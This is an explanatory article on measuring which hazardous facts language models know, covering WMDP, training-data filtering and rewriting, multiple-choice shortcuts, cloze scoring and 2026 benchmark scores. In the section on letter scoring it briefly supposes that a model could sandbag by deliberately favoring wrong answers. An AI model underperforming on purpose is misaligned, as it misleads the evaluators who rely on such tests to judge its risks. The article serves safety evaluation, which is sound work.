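# Measuring what hazardous facts a pretrained language model knows, however its training text framed them

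## Knowing a fact, stating it, and how training text presented it

Language models learn facts from the text they train on, including hazardous ones such as how a pathogen spreads, how a poison forms, or how to break into a computer. To show that a safeguard worked, developers measure which of these hazardous facts a model has learned, and outsiders do the same to check the claim. Most published tests use harmless, closely related facts instead, chiefly those in WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions. A model's answers are indirect evidence of what it has learned, because it can learn a fact and still fail to produce it. The same fact can also appear in the training text in different forms, such as a laboratory manual, a news report, a thriller, or a text rewritten to warn against using it.

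### How a model comes to hold a fact

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any text, it computes a probability for each possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", a model that has learned this fact gives "Canberra" a high probability and "Perth" a low one.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. The model learns facts from the text, without anyone labeling them, because they help with prediction.

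Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. It has not been trained to follow or refuse instructions, so it may continue a question with an answer or with another similar question.

Later training turns a base model into an assistant. In refusal training, one part of this process, developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals. This changes how the model answers such requests, but can leave intact most of what the model learned earlier.

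A hidden state is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. It can contain information that never appears in the output.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the values in a model's hidden state, fitted on labeled examples to predict a property such as whether an answer is correct. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of recall failures, lists several earlier works in which researchers used probes to find the correct answer in a model's internal states when the model's output was wrong.

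### Why the right answer fails to appear

If a model does not produce "Canberra" when tested on the capital of Australia, there are at least four possible explanations, and each leaves different evidence.

| Explanation | What the tester sees | What would give it away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model never learned the fact | "Sydney", or a different city each time | No rewording brings out "Canberra", and the model gives it no more probability than other Australian cities |
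| The model knows the fact and withholds it | A polite refusal to discuss capitals | The base model underneath completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" |
| The question format fails to bring the fact out | "Sydney" in reply to the direct question | "Canberra" appears when the prompt is "Australia's capital city is" |
| The model did not understand the task | Given four lettered cities, it always picks A, or writes another quiz question | It does just as badly on the easiest facts, until the prompt includes a few worked examples |

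Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separated wrong answers from models that lack the fact from wrong answers from models that have it, and found errors despite knowledge across models and datasets. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, turned a similar split into a measurement. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, wrote ten questions for each, and collected eight responses per question from 13 models. The grade of a question q is its share of correct answers among the responses that a grader could mark right or wrong:

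g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

A fact counts as encoded, meaning stored in the weights, if the grade exceeds 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that reproduce the source passage up to the point where the answer appears. It counts as known only if the grade exceeds 0.5 on all four ordinary questions about it. Two of these questions give the first half of the fact and ask for the second, and the other two do the reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they could not recall 25 to 33 percent of them. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, a model may correctly name the club where Oasis played its first gig but fail to say which band played its first gig there.

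The looser definition matters more for hazardous facts, because a person who wants the fact can keep rephrasing the question until one version works. Hazardous facts are also likely to be rare. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models encoded obscure facts almost as often as popular ones, but recall was often more than 25 percentage points lower for the obscure facts. If that carries over from Wikipedia to specialist biology, ordinary questions will understate a model's knowledge most for rare, hazardous facts.

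Rephrasing a question can itself test whether a model knows a fact. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reword the same question without adding hints and treat the knowledge as accessible if any version brings out the right answer. They distinguish expressions of uncertainty, such as "I don't know", from confident errors. Adding rewordings can only move facts from inaccessible to accessible, so the measured share of inaccessible facts is an upper bound. The rule is lenient because one lucky guess among many attempts counts as access. Questioning also cannot fully settle what a model knows, since, as Kim and colleagues concede, an outside observer cannot distinguish a fact that is stored but unreachable from one that was never stored.

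Withholding is easiest to see in a model trained to withhold. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) trained a model to refuse hazardous questions, and to predict the hazardous answers to the same questions when a special marker preceded the answer. They sorted its free-form answers into correct, refused and incorrect. But a refusal is poor evidence of knowledge, because a model that habitually declines questions about capitals, for example, will also decline those it could not have answered.

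Misunderstanding the task is mostly a problem for base models. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed evaluation standard, points out that picking a lettered option is unnatural for a system that only predicts the next token. It describes an alternative, the cloze test, which scores each candidate answer separately by its probability. Another remedy is to teach the format, as Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did in *Alignment Pretraining* by putting a billion tokens of multiple-choice material into the last stage of base-model training. Assistants can instead have trouble with sentence completion. Calderon and colleagues added a question to their sentence-completion task because a post-trained model may continue the sentence plausibly without stating the fact.

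In practice, a misunderstood task and an unhelpful format are hard to tell apart. The distinction still matters because a misunderstood task lowers every score in that format, while an unhelpful format hides only some of the facts the model knows.

### Deleting hazardous documents

These distinctions matter in practice because some developers now change their training text for safety, either by deleting hazardous documents or by rewriting them. Deletion is meant to keep the model from learning the hazardous facts, while rewriting is meant to let it learn them.

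O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed public experiment on deletion, reported in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on 550 billion tokens per model. The first 500 billion tokens were general web text, and the last 50 billion, the "annealing" phase, included a larger share of instructional and specialist material. They skipped formal instruction tuning, so a learned habit of refusing is unlikely to explain a low score.

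Their filter has two stages:

- A keyword blocklist. Another language model drew up the terms from 24,453 documents on biothreat-related subjects that the makers of WMDP had assembled, and the list came to about 6,000 entries. Any document with two or more of the terms goes forward for review, and more than 90 percent of documents pass without it.
- A classifier. This is a small language model, fine-tuned on 198,184 examples of biothreat-related, general-biology and ordinary text, which estimates whether a flagged document really belongs to the unwanted subject.

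The "strong filter" deletes every document the blocklist flags, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42 percent of the web documents and 9.36 percent of the annealing documents. The "weak filter" treats the web documents the same way and uses the classifier only in the annealing phase, where it removed 4.96 percent of documents. The two filtered models therefore differ only in the last eleventh of their training, which is a smaller difference than a reader might expect from the names.

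Both filtered models are compared with a baseline trained on the unfiltered text. The architecture and training settings were the same, and the filtered models saw some of their remaining documents twice so that they also trained on 550 billion tokens. EleutherAI, the open-model research group that led the work, explains in its blog post on *Deep Ignorance* that this match allows causal claims about the filter.

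This kind of filter selects documents by subject. A manual and a public-health warning about the same pathogen share most of their vocabulary, so the blocklist will usually catch both. If the filter works, the model should not know the fact, however documents framed it. A document that the filter misses probably mentions the fact in passing and contains fewer than two of the listed terms, and it could have any framing.

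O'Brien and colleagues suspect that deleting training documents works better for removing knowledge than for changing behavior, because precise scientific facts come from a small subset of documents, while a tendency such as toxicity does not depend on precise facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds filtering more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviors, and adds that whether a text is harmful depends on its context. O'Brien and colleagues removed whole documents, whereas the later paper *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens. It concedes that for dual-use information, which has both legitimate and harmful applications, developers care mainly about what a model does for its users and less about what it knows, an idea similar to the one behind rewriting training text.

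### Rewriting them instead

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep the information in harmful web text but change the context in which it is presented. Their pipeline first gives each text a safety score from 0 (harmless) to 5. A prompted language model and a small fine-tuned classifier each score the text, and the pipeline uses the higher score to miss as little harmful text as possible.

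The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 rewrites texts that score 1 to 3. It is instructed to put a disclaimer or some context before any sensitive idea, explain why the material is sensitive, and write sentences that remain safe when read alone. Twelve prompts vary the form, from podcasts to classroom lectures. The rewrites total more than 100 billion tokens. Texts that score 4 or 5 become dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and those dialogues then become articles with a moral lesson.

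The training recipe also includes unsafe passages with a warning token scattered through them, at about 5 percent of positions. A model trained on the full recipe could therefore learn a fact from a tagged original even if the rewritten version had lost it. A follow-up study, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), varied when such material enters pretraining.

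Maini and colleagues say that rewriting preserves the information in a text, but their own example gives some reason for doubt. The original is a photo archive's caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynchings are a painful part of the country's history, bound up with racism. The printed part of the conversation keeps this moral context but mentions neither Duluth nor 1920. One example proves little about 100 billion tokens, and the conversation continues past the printed part. Still, hazardous facts are usually particulars, such as a quantity or a name, and only a test of the trained model can show whether it learned them. The safety tests in *Safety Pretraining* measure behavior rather than knowledge, by counting how often a model goes along with harmful requests.

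### Framing in the training text, wording in the test

The literature tends to use "framing" both for how the training text presented a fact and for how a test question is phrased. *FramingQA* (2026) uses the word for questions that lean toward a particular answer, and *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Model Knowledge* (2023) uses "prompt framing" when it compares sentence completion, direct questions and true-or-false checks. Below, "framing" refers only to the training text and "wording" only to the test.

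A test can give steady scores when its questions are reworded and still favor models whose training text presented a fact in a particular way, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose one model read in an atlas that Canberra is Australia's capital, and another read a page on common mistakes that warns readers not to write "Sydney". Averaging over twenty wordings of the question limits the influence of any one wording, but the test might still favor the first model because all twenty sound like an atlas. A single fixed question might treat the two models alike, yet both might get it wrong once a synonym replaces one of its words. Steadiness under rewording is the better studied property. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), for instance, measured how synonyms and changes of sentence structure affect the scores and rankings of 23 models.

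Evidence on the training side is more limited. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) invented events that no model could have read about and described them in news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts, as well as in structured lists of facts. They trained base models on this material and gave them multiple-choice questions about the events. The lists helped least, even though the model had memorized most of them. Presentation clearly made a difference, but there were far fewer lists than documents, so the effect of style cannot be separated from that of variety. Scores also rose on questions about events left out of the training text, so part of the gain came from familiarity with the material's general style.

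Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, come closer to separating what a model knows from how its training text phrased it. They trained one model on English text and another on the same text translated into Spanish and back. They also compared English models with Spanish models trained on a translation of the English text. If translation preserved the content, the models in each comparison could learn the same facts. When scored by which answer option they found most probable on a set of school science questions, the one-billion-parameter English model got 71.6 percent and its Spanish counterpart 66.3 percent. When both had to write out their answers, they scored 33.1 and 33.2 percent.

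None of these studies compares a manual with a warning about the same hazardous fact, but they show that a good test should give two models the same score when they hold the same facts, whatever style of text they learned from. It should also detect real differences in knowledge, because a model may learn a fact less well from a warning than from a manual. "Framing-invariant" describes this aim but is not an established name for a class of tests, and published methods meet it to different degrees. Janeiro and colleagues, for example, gave every answer option several paraphrases and counted only the most probable one, which reduced the gaps between their matched models from more than two points to less than one.

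## Testing with multiple-choice questions

The standard public test of hazardous knowledge is WMDP, a set of 3,668 four-option questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The format suits base models because they only have to give one letter a higher probability than the other three, and the test takes little enough compute to repeat on every version of a model. But a model can get many of the biology questions right without knowing the facts, so a raw score is weak evidence of knowledge.

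### Writing a public test about dangerous subjects

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that cost more than $200,000. Academics and technical consultants in the three fields began with threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to complete. They then wrote questions about what an attacker would need to know to complete those steps, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each question.

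Publishing dangerous questions with their answers would help attackers, so Li and colleagues wrote the WMDP questions about knowledge that is a precursor, a neighbor or a component of the dangerous kind. Similarly, a bakery could test whether a rival has learned its secret bread recipe, without revealing the recipe, by asking how gluten forms (a precursor), how to bake a similar loaf (a neighbor), or how to keep the sourdough starter alive (a component). A rival who gets all of this wrong probably lacks the recipe, but one who gets it right may or may not have it. Li and colleagues likewise take a low WMDP score as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but they do not take a high score as proof that the model is dangerous.

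To keep sensitive material out, the team dropped any question that worried a domain expert. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts reviewed every question in those fields. Outside lawyers helped check the set against US export controls. The number of questions has changed since the first release, which had 4,157 according to the Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*. Anyone comparing old scores with new ones should check which release they come from.

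Li and colleagues removed 122 sensitive questions from the biology part and kept them as a private test of whether the public questions are a good proxy. They gave both sets to Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, before and after unlearning. Accuracy on the public biology questions fell from 63.7 to 31.2 percent, and accuracy on the private ones was similar to accuracy on the public ones both times. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one model measured twice, and with 122 questions the sampling error is about 4 points. It also does not show whether public and private scores would fall together if a developer filtered the training text instead.

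Much of the cybersecurity part tests skill rather than knowledge of facts. At least 598 of its questions fall into categories where the model has to interpret a piece of code or a network packet, which it can do by reasoning about the material provided. The biology part is closer to a test of recall.

The other limitation is that many of the biology questions came from research papers. Their wording is probably closer to a scientific article than to a news report or a safety warning, which could favor a model that learned its facts from articles. O'Brien and colleagues drew their filter's keywords from the same collection of papers, so their test and filter cover nearly the same topics. A lower score after filtering is therefore weaker evidence about hazardous biology that those papers don't cover.

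### Comparing the probabilities of four letters

In the usual procedure, which Li and colleagues followed, the prompt consists of a line announcing multiple-choice questions, then the question, the four options with their letters, and the word "Answer:". The scoring program compares the probabilities that the model gives to the four letters as the next token, and takes the most probable:

answer = the letter L among A, B, C and D with the highest P(L | prompt)

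A question about the capital of Australia might have the options (A) Sydney, (B) Perth, (C) Canberra and (D) Hobart. A model might give A a probability of 6 percent, B 1 percent, C 9 percent and D 1 percent. The other 83 percent goes to tokens that are not option letters, such as the first word of a refusal. The program records C, the most probable of the four letters, which is correct.

The model does not have to write a sentence or agree to help, so a habit of refusing does not lower its score as long as it doesn't change how the model ranks the four answer letters. Some safeguards do change that ranking. Circuit breaking, for example, disrupts the model's processing of the subject itself. A model could also sandbag by favoring wrong letters on purpose.

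O'Brien and colleagues tested two open models in both base and instruction-trained versions, and their results give some indirect evidence that ordinary assistant training has little effect on multiple-choice scores. On the biology questions, OLMo-2 7B scored 67.32 percent as a base model and 66.38 percent after instruction training, and Gemma-3 4B went from 61.04 to 63.86 percent. Instruction training involves much more than refusals, so this does not isolate their effect, but if refusals lowered scores in this format, the instruction-trained versions should have done clearly worse.

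Letter scoring also helps make the measurement independent of how the training text framed a fact. The answer is only a letter, so a model can't repeat a warning it was trained on or get credit for sounding like a manual. The wording of the questions can still favor a model that learned the fact from one kind of text over the other.

### Finding the answer without the question

Always choosing the longest option would get 46 percent of the WMDP biology questions right, according to O'Brien and colleagues, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Correct options tend to be longer because they often need a qualification to be strictly true. If three options are "Sydney", "Perth" and "Hobart", and the fourth is "Canberra, a planned city chosen as a compromise between two rivals", a test-taker can guess the answer without seeing the question.

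O'Brien and colleagues measured the problem more generally by giving three language models the answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B chose the right option 54.67 percent of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38 percent and OLMo 2 32B 50.12 percent. They included Llama 3.3 because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out, so it is unlikely to have memorized the answers. It still did best, and its score without the questions was slightly higher than the 52.79 percent that their own unfiltered model, about a tenth of its size, got with them.

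All three models chose correctly on 405 questions, or 31.81 percent of the biology part. O'Brien and colleagues classified these as open to shortcuts and removed them, leaving 868. Luck explains very few of the 405, since three random guessers would all be right on about 20 of the 1,273 questions. If the models had kept their actual accuracies but their correct answers had been independent of each other, all three would have been right on only about 180, so they must have been responding to many of the same cues.

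Some of those cues may depend on knowledge of the subject. When the options are full statements, a model that knows the subject can sometimes pick the only true one without seeing the question, just as a geographer could pick "Hobart is in Tasmania" over three false statements. Removing such a question eliminates a shortcut but also discards a question on which knowledge helps. The results for the filtered models, given below, suggest that this happened fairly often.

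The published figures show that the 868 remaining questions also contain shortcuts. Llama 3.3 70B was right on about 696 of the 1,273 questions without seeing them. Subtracting the 405 removed questions leaves 291, or 33.5 percent of the 868. The same calculation gives 28.7 percent for Llama 4 Scout and 26.8 percent for OLMo 2 32B. Another model might do better, because the selection removed only the questions that all three models could guess.

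O'Brien and colleagues also ran into the shortcut problem when they tried to suppress hazardous knowledge further by training models on false biology. They had another language model rewrite WMDP's collection of biology papers with incorrect details. One version contained errors meant to escape a non-expert, and the other was full of irrelevant high-school cell biology. Fine-tuning on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores instead. False text should not teach correct answers, and the researchers suspect that it made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the options.

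The same thing could happen with rewritten training text. A rewrite keeps the vocabulary of its subject even if it loses the hazardous detail, so a model trained on rewrites might gain several points on WMDP without learning that detail.

### What the scores show about filtering

O'Brien and colleagues report accuracy on the full biology part and on each piece of it, in percent:

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 remaining questions |
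| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 52.79 | 73.33 | 43.20 |
| Strong filter | 39.91 | 49.14 | 34.68 |
| Weak filter | 41.16 | 56.79 | 33.87 |

On all questions, the strongly filtered model is 12.9 points behind the unfiltered one. On the 868 it is 8.5 points behind. It might seem that a third of the filter's effect was an illusion, but the unfiltered model also has less to lose on the harder questions. A fairer comparison takes the accuracy above the 25 percent that guessing gives, and asks how much of it the filter removed:

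share removed = (unfiltered − filtered) / (unfiltered − 25)

For the strong filter, this share is 46.3 percent (12.88 / 27.79) on all questions and 46.8 percent (8.52 / 18.20) on the 868 left after dropping the shortcut questions. By this measure, dropping them hardly changes the estimate of the strong filter's effect. For the weak filter, the share rises from 41.8 to 51.3 percent.

On the shortcut questions, the strongly filtered model scored 24 points lower than the unfiltered one, a much wider gap than on the 868. Deleting biology documents should have made little difference if models answered these questions only by noticing length and similar clues. Knowledge of biology evidently helps, whether the model uses it to recall the fact or only to dismiss implausible options. The strongly filtered model's overall score of 39.91 percent is also below the 46 percent that always choosing the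 longest answer would have scored, so a model does not necessarily use a shortcut that exists in a test.

The measure depends on the assumption that a model without the knowledge scores 25 percent. If such a model could answer 30 percent of the 868 questions correctly from the options alone, about the average for the three models above, the share removed would be 8.52 / 13.20, or 65 percent. The filtered models scored about as well on the full questions as Llama 3.3 70B did from the options alone. Much of their apparent remaining knowledge could therefore be skill at picking answers from the options, although a model with 6.9 billion parameters is probably worse at this than one with 70 billion. Giving only the options to the same models that take the full test would check this directly.

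The published figures also contain a small inconsistency. The weighted average of the accuracies on the 405 and the 868 questions should equal the accuracy on all 1,273. It does for the unfiltered and weakly filtered models, but for the strongly filtered model it is 39.28 percent instead of the reported 39.91. The difference amounts to eight questions and does not affect the conclusion, but it is a reason not to rely on the decimals.

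A set of 868 questions is only a sample of the questions that someone could have asked. For a model with true accuracy p on n questions, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to sampling, is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 35 percent accuracy on 868 questions, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a 95 percent interval extends about 3.2 points either way. The difference between two models has a larger standard error, about 2.3 points if we treat their scores as independent. (They answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison would probably be more precise.) The 8.5-point gap between the unfiltered and strongly filtered models is 3.7 times that error, so the choice of questions is very unlikely to explain it.

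By contrast, the 0.8-point difference between the two filters on the 868 questions is not meaningful. The weakly filtered model scored lower on those questions and the strongly filtered model scored lower on the full set, but neither result shows which filter works better. The estimates of the share removed, 46.3 and 46.8 percent, are also less certain than they look. The standard error is about 10 points on the 868 questions and 6 on the full set, so their close agreement is partly luck. None of these errors includes chance differences between training runs, which a tester could estimate only by training each kind of model several times.

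The smaller set may not matter much for ranking ordinary models. O'Brien and colleagues tested six other open models of similar size, which scored from 61.04 to 72.43 percent on all the biology questions. When only the 868 questions counted, these six and the unfiltered model each lost between 8 and 10 points, and the order of the seven stayed the same. The smaller set is more useful for interpreting the level of a score, for example to decide whether a model is close to guessing.

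### Could the filtered models simply be worse at quizzes?

A filter that deletes documents about pathogens will also delete some biology quizzes. Models trained on the filtered data might then do badly on multiple-choice questions because they have had less practice with the format. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training finished models on 98,764 more multiple-choice documents, about 36 million tokens. They took the documents from the training portion of MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, and ran them through the keyword filter first so that the training would not teach the hazardous biology.

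The unfiltered model rose from 43.55 percent (slightly different from the figure in the table above) to 45.62 percent on the 868 questions. The weakly filtered model rose from 33.87 to 35.83 percent. Both gained about 2 points, so the gap barely changed, from 9.7 to 9.8 points. If lack of practice had caused the gap, the filtered model should have caught up at least a little. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that its lower score most likely reflects missing knowledge. They also note that both models had already trained on many quiz questions, because the last stage of their training included 8.43 billion tokens from Flan, a large collection of instructions and questions.

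The filtered model also did almost as well as the unfiltered one on general questions in the same format, scoring 44.74 percent on MMLU against 45.70 percent, so filtering is unlikely to have damaged its general test-taking ability. One drawback of the extra practice was that MMLU scores fell by 2 to 3 points in both models, even though the practice questions came from MMLU's own training data.

This control accounts for familiarity with the format but not for the shortcuts. Both models could have become equally good at the format while the unfiltered one still used its broader knowledge of biology to eliminate bad options. The extra training also involved only the weak filter, although the strong one would probably give similar results.

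### Scores in 2026

GPT-4, the strongest model that Li and colleagues tested when WMDP came out, did well on biology but much less well on cybersecurity. Since then, the leading models have nearly saturated the test. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (June 2026) gives scores for its own models and several competitors, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) gives scores for two versions of Grok. All figures are percentages, and a dash means the source gives no score.

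| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 82.2 | 64.7 | 55.3 | Li and colleagues |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85.9 | 77.1 | – | Meta |
| Kimi K2.5 | 86.8 | 82.0 | – | Meta |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.7 | 81.0 | 91.0 | Meta |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 90.1 | Meta |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.1 | 85.6 | 90.5 | Meta |
| Muse Spark | 88.4 | 85.6 | 89.8 | Meta |
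| Muse Spark Contemplating | 90.3 | 87.2 | 91.1 | Meta |
| Grok 4.5 | 90.9 | 87.3 | 83.2 | xAI |
| Grok 4.6 | 90.0 | 85.3 | 90.1 | xAI |

For comparison, Meta cites a baseline of about 60 percent for experts on a subset of the biology and chemistry questions. At 90 percent accuracy on 1,273 questions, the standard error is 0.8 points, so most of the differences among the leading models in the biology column are too small to interpret. The largest recent change is in cybersecurity, where Grok's score rose from 83.2 to 90.1 percent between versions. xAI gave the newer model extra training on programming, which may have helped with the many questions that involve reading code.

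These figures are not directly comparable with the probabilities a base model assigns to the answer letters. Meta scores the answers its models write, and uses another language model to credit correct answers given in the wrong format. The models also reason before they answer, which can help them eliminate options. Muse Spark Contemplating, which adds longer reasoning and several cooperating agents to Muse Spark, scored between 1 and 2 points higher in each field. Sampling error could produce a difference of about that size in any one field, though the direction is the same in all three.

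Models can also refuse questions that require written answers. Meta removes refusals and errors before it calculates accuracy. If a model refused 10 of 100 questions and got 81 of the other 90 right, this method would give it 90 percent, while counting refusals as wrong would give it 81 percent. The choice makes little difference for Muse Spark Contemplating in cybersecurity, where it refused fewer than 1 percent of the questions. xAI instead runs the test without the public version's safeguards. Reports can easily omit such details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent model reports with STREAM, a checklist of what developers should disclose about their tests.

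Some developers still report WMDP, usually alongside harder tests. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* listed a system card that combined WMDP's biology and chemistry parts with BioLP-Bench, a test on laboratory protocols, and a text-only version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). VCT tests troubleshooting of virology experiments, and its full version includes images. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, developed it with the Center for AI Safety, along with similar tests on molecular biology and on human pathogens. Meta runs all three tests in a format where more than one option can be correct, which makes lucky guesses rarer.

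Models with similar WMDP scores can have very different VCT scores. In Meta's results, Llama 4 Maverick scores 4.4 points lower than Muse Spark Contemplating on WMDP's biology questions, but 25.8 points lower on VCT (26.1 percent against 51.9 percent). xAI reports that Grok 4.6 scores 67.4 percent on VCT, but comparing that figure with Meta's is risky because the test conditions differed.

ProtocolQA, another common addition, presents laboratory protocols with deliberate errors, and the model has to find what needs fixing. Meta uses the multiple-choice version and lets models abstain, counting only the questions they attempt. xAI uses an open-ended version in which the model must name the most important mistake, so there are no answer options to exploit. *GPT-5.5 Instant*, OpenAI's safety document for that model, also lists open-ended ProtocolQA, along with virology troubleshooting and a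 test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that protocols tend to leave out.

### Knowing facts and being able to use them

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model that scores high on the WMDP questions may lack the reasoning to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps a long task requires. O'Brien and colleagues add that real biological risk may depend on abilities such as interpreting images and using software tools, which these questions do not test.

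Cybersecurity offers the clearest evidence because it has practical tests for comparison. Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.6 score 89.8 and 90.1 percent on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Meta reports 65.4 percent for Muse Spark and 93.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce known software flaws, the figures are 43.5 and 66.6 percent. The Claude results come from Anthropic, whose Cybench run left out three of the 40 challenges, but Claude would still be far ahead if it had failed all three. Two models with almost the same knowledge score can evidently differ greatly in what they can do with that knowledge.

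xAI found that Grok's biology scores changed in different directions between versions, depending on the test. Accuracy on WMDP barely changed, from 90.9 to 90.0 percent. Accuracy on practical laboratory questions from LAB-Bench, the collection that includes ProtocolQA, rose from 71.1 to 80.7 percent, while accuracy on open-ended ProtocolQA fell from 87.0 to 79.6 percent. When SecureBio assessed a developer's unreleased model, the model scored above all the human experts on static knowledge tests, but its results on multi-step tasks were less conclusive. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* has separate sections for dual-use knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, for scientific work by agents, and for the bottlenecks that pose the highest risk.

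Some critics argue that knowledge is the wrong thing to measure because the real obstacles for an attacker are materials and equipment. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may weaken those obstacles, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around them. Even if they are right, knowledge is only one ingredient of risk, and a WMDP score does not estimate how much a model would help an attacker. Practical ability matters less when the aim is only to find out whether a change to the training text kept a model from learning certain facts. The main difficulty then is that the model sees the four options and can use them to work out answers it could not have produced without them.

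## Scoring answers by likelihood, without showing the options

In a cloze test, the prompt contains the question but not the answer options, and the tester measures how probable each candidate answer is as a continuation. This prevents the model from comparing the options or picking the longest one. On WMDP's biology questions, filtered models score 34 to 41 percent in the lettered format, depending on the question set, but about 25 percent in the cloze format, which is no better than guessing. Models also score much lower on harmless questions in the cloze format, so part of the drop may come from the format rather than missing knowledge.

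### Scoring one answer at a time

O'Brien and colleagues follow the usual procedure:

1. The tester writes a prompt that contains the question and ends with "Answer:".
2. The tester adds the first candidate answer, and the model computes the probability of each of its tokens, given the question and the tokens before it.
3. The tester adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and divides the sum by the number of tokens.
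4. The tester does the same for the other candidates, starting again from the bare question each time, and takes the one with the highest average as the model's answer.

For an answer a with n tokens, the score is:

score(a) = [log P(a₁ | question) + log P(a₂ | question, a₁) + … + log P(aₙ | question, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)] / n

Dividing by n normalizes the score for length. A log-probability is never above zero, so each extra token can only lower the sum, and without the division shorter answers would tend to score higher.

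For example, Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa on a poplar panel. Suppose the question is what he painted it on, and two candidates get these invented scores:

| Answer | Tokens | Sum | Average per token | Average per character |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| stretched canvas | 2 | −3.0 | −1.5 | −0.19 |
| a panel of poplar wood | 5 | −5.0 | −1.0 | −0.23 |

The sum and the average per character both favor the canvas, which is wrong, while the average per token favors the panel. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) includes dividing by characters among the normalizations it compares. An advantage of this method is that the divisor doesn't depend on how a model splits words into tokens. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in more than 100 languages, divides by bytes for base models.

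Averaging per token can also overcorrect. When asked for the capital of Vietnam, a model might assign a log-probability of −1.0 to "Hanoi", which is a single token, and −3.0 to the first token of "Ho Chi Minh City". After "Ho", the other three tokens are almost certain, at perhaps −0.05 each. The wrong answer then averages −0.79 per token and scores higher than "Hanoi".

As in the lettered format, a habit of refusing matters less than it would in conversation, but it can still distort the averages, mainly with assistants. Suppose a refusal takes up 90 percent of the probability at the first token and shrinks all the candidates equally. Every sum falls by about 2.3, so their order stays the same. But the average falls by 2.3 for a one-token answer and by only 0.46 for a five-token one, which favors longer answers.

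Counting right and wrong answers hides gradual learning. If the right answer's probability rises from 1 to 10 percent while a wrong answer's stays at 12 percent, accuracy does not change. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from training data to a model's answers, therefore also reports the correct answer's length-normalized probability, e raised to the average log-probability. For the poplar panel, this probability is 0.37. Qian and colleagues found that the right answer's probability was a more useful signal than accuracy for small models, but that accuracy became competitive for larger ones.

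### Filtered models score no better than chance

Some questions make no sense without their options, for example when one option is "All of the above". O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to identify these among the 1,273 biology questions and removed 197, leaving 1,076. This selection is separate from the one that produced the 868-question subset, so at least 208 of the 405 shortcut questions are still in the cloze set. However, hiding the options should weaken the shortcuts.

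The unfiltered model scored 36.34 percent on the cloze set. The strongly filtered model scored 24.44 percent and the weakly filtered one 26.77 percent, and two other combinations of the same filters gave 25.19 and 25.74 percent. Guessing would score about 25 percent, and the standard error near that score is 1.3 points, so none of the four filtered models clearly differs from guessing.

Filtering therefore removed a much larger share of above-chance accuracy here than in the lettered format. The strong filter removed 105 percent, leaving the model slightly below chance, and the weak filter removed 84 percent, each with a standard error of about 12 points. On the 868 lettered questions, the strong filter removed 47 percent and the weak filter 51 percent.

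One explanation is that the filtered models earned most of their remaining score on the lettered questions by choosing well among visible options. Another is that the cloze test is too hard to detect the knowledge they still have. Even the unfiltered model scores only 11 points above chance, and a 95 percent interval around a filtered model's score extends 2.6 points either way, so a filtered model could keep about a fifth of the unfiltered model's advantage without the test detecting it. Some knowledge might also appear only in the hidden states and not in the output probabilities.

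Which safeguard appears to work better also depends on the format. In O'Brien and colleagues' results, circuit breaking suppressed correct answers slightly more than filtering did in the lettered format, and slightly less in the cloze format. A developer could therefore make either safeguard look better by reporting only one format.

O'Brien and colleagues have published the cloze questions and the models, so anyone can rerun the comparison. The cloze file has about 1,270 rows rather than 1,076, so a tester should first check whether it still includes the 197 excluded questions.

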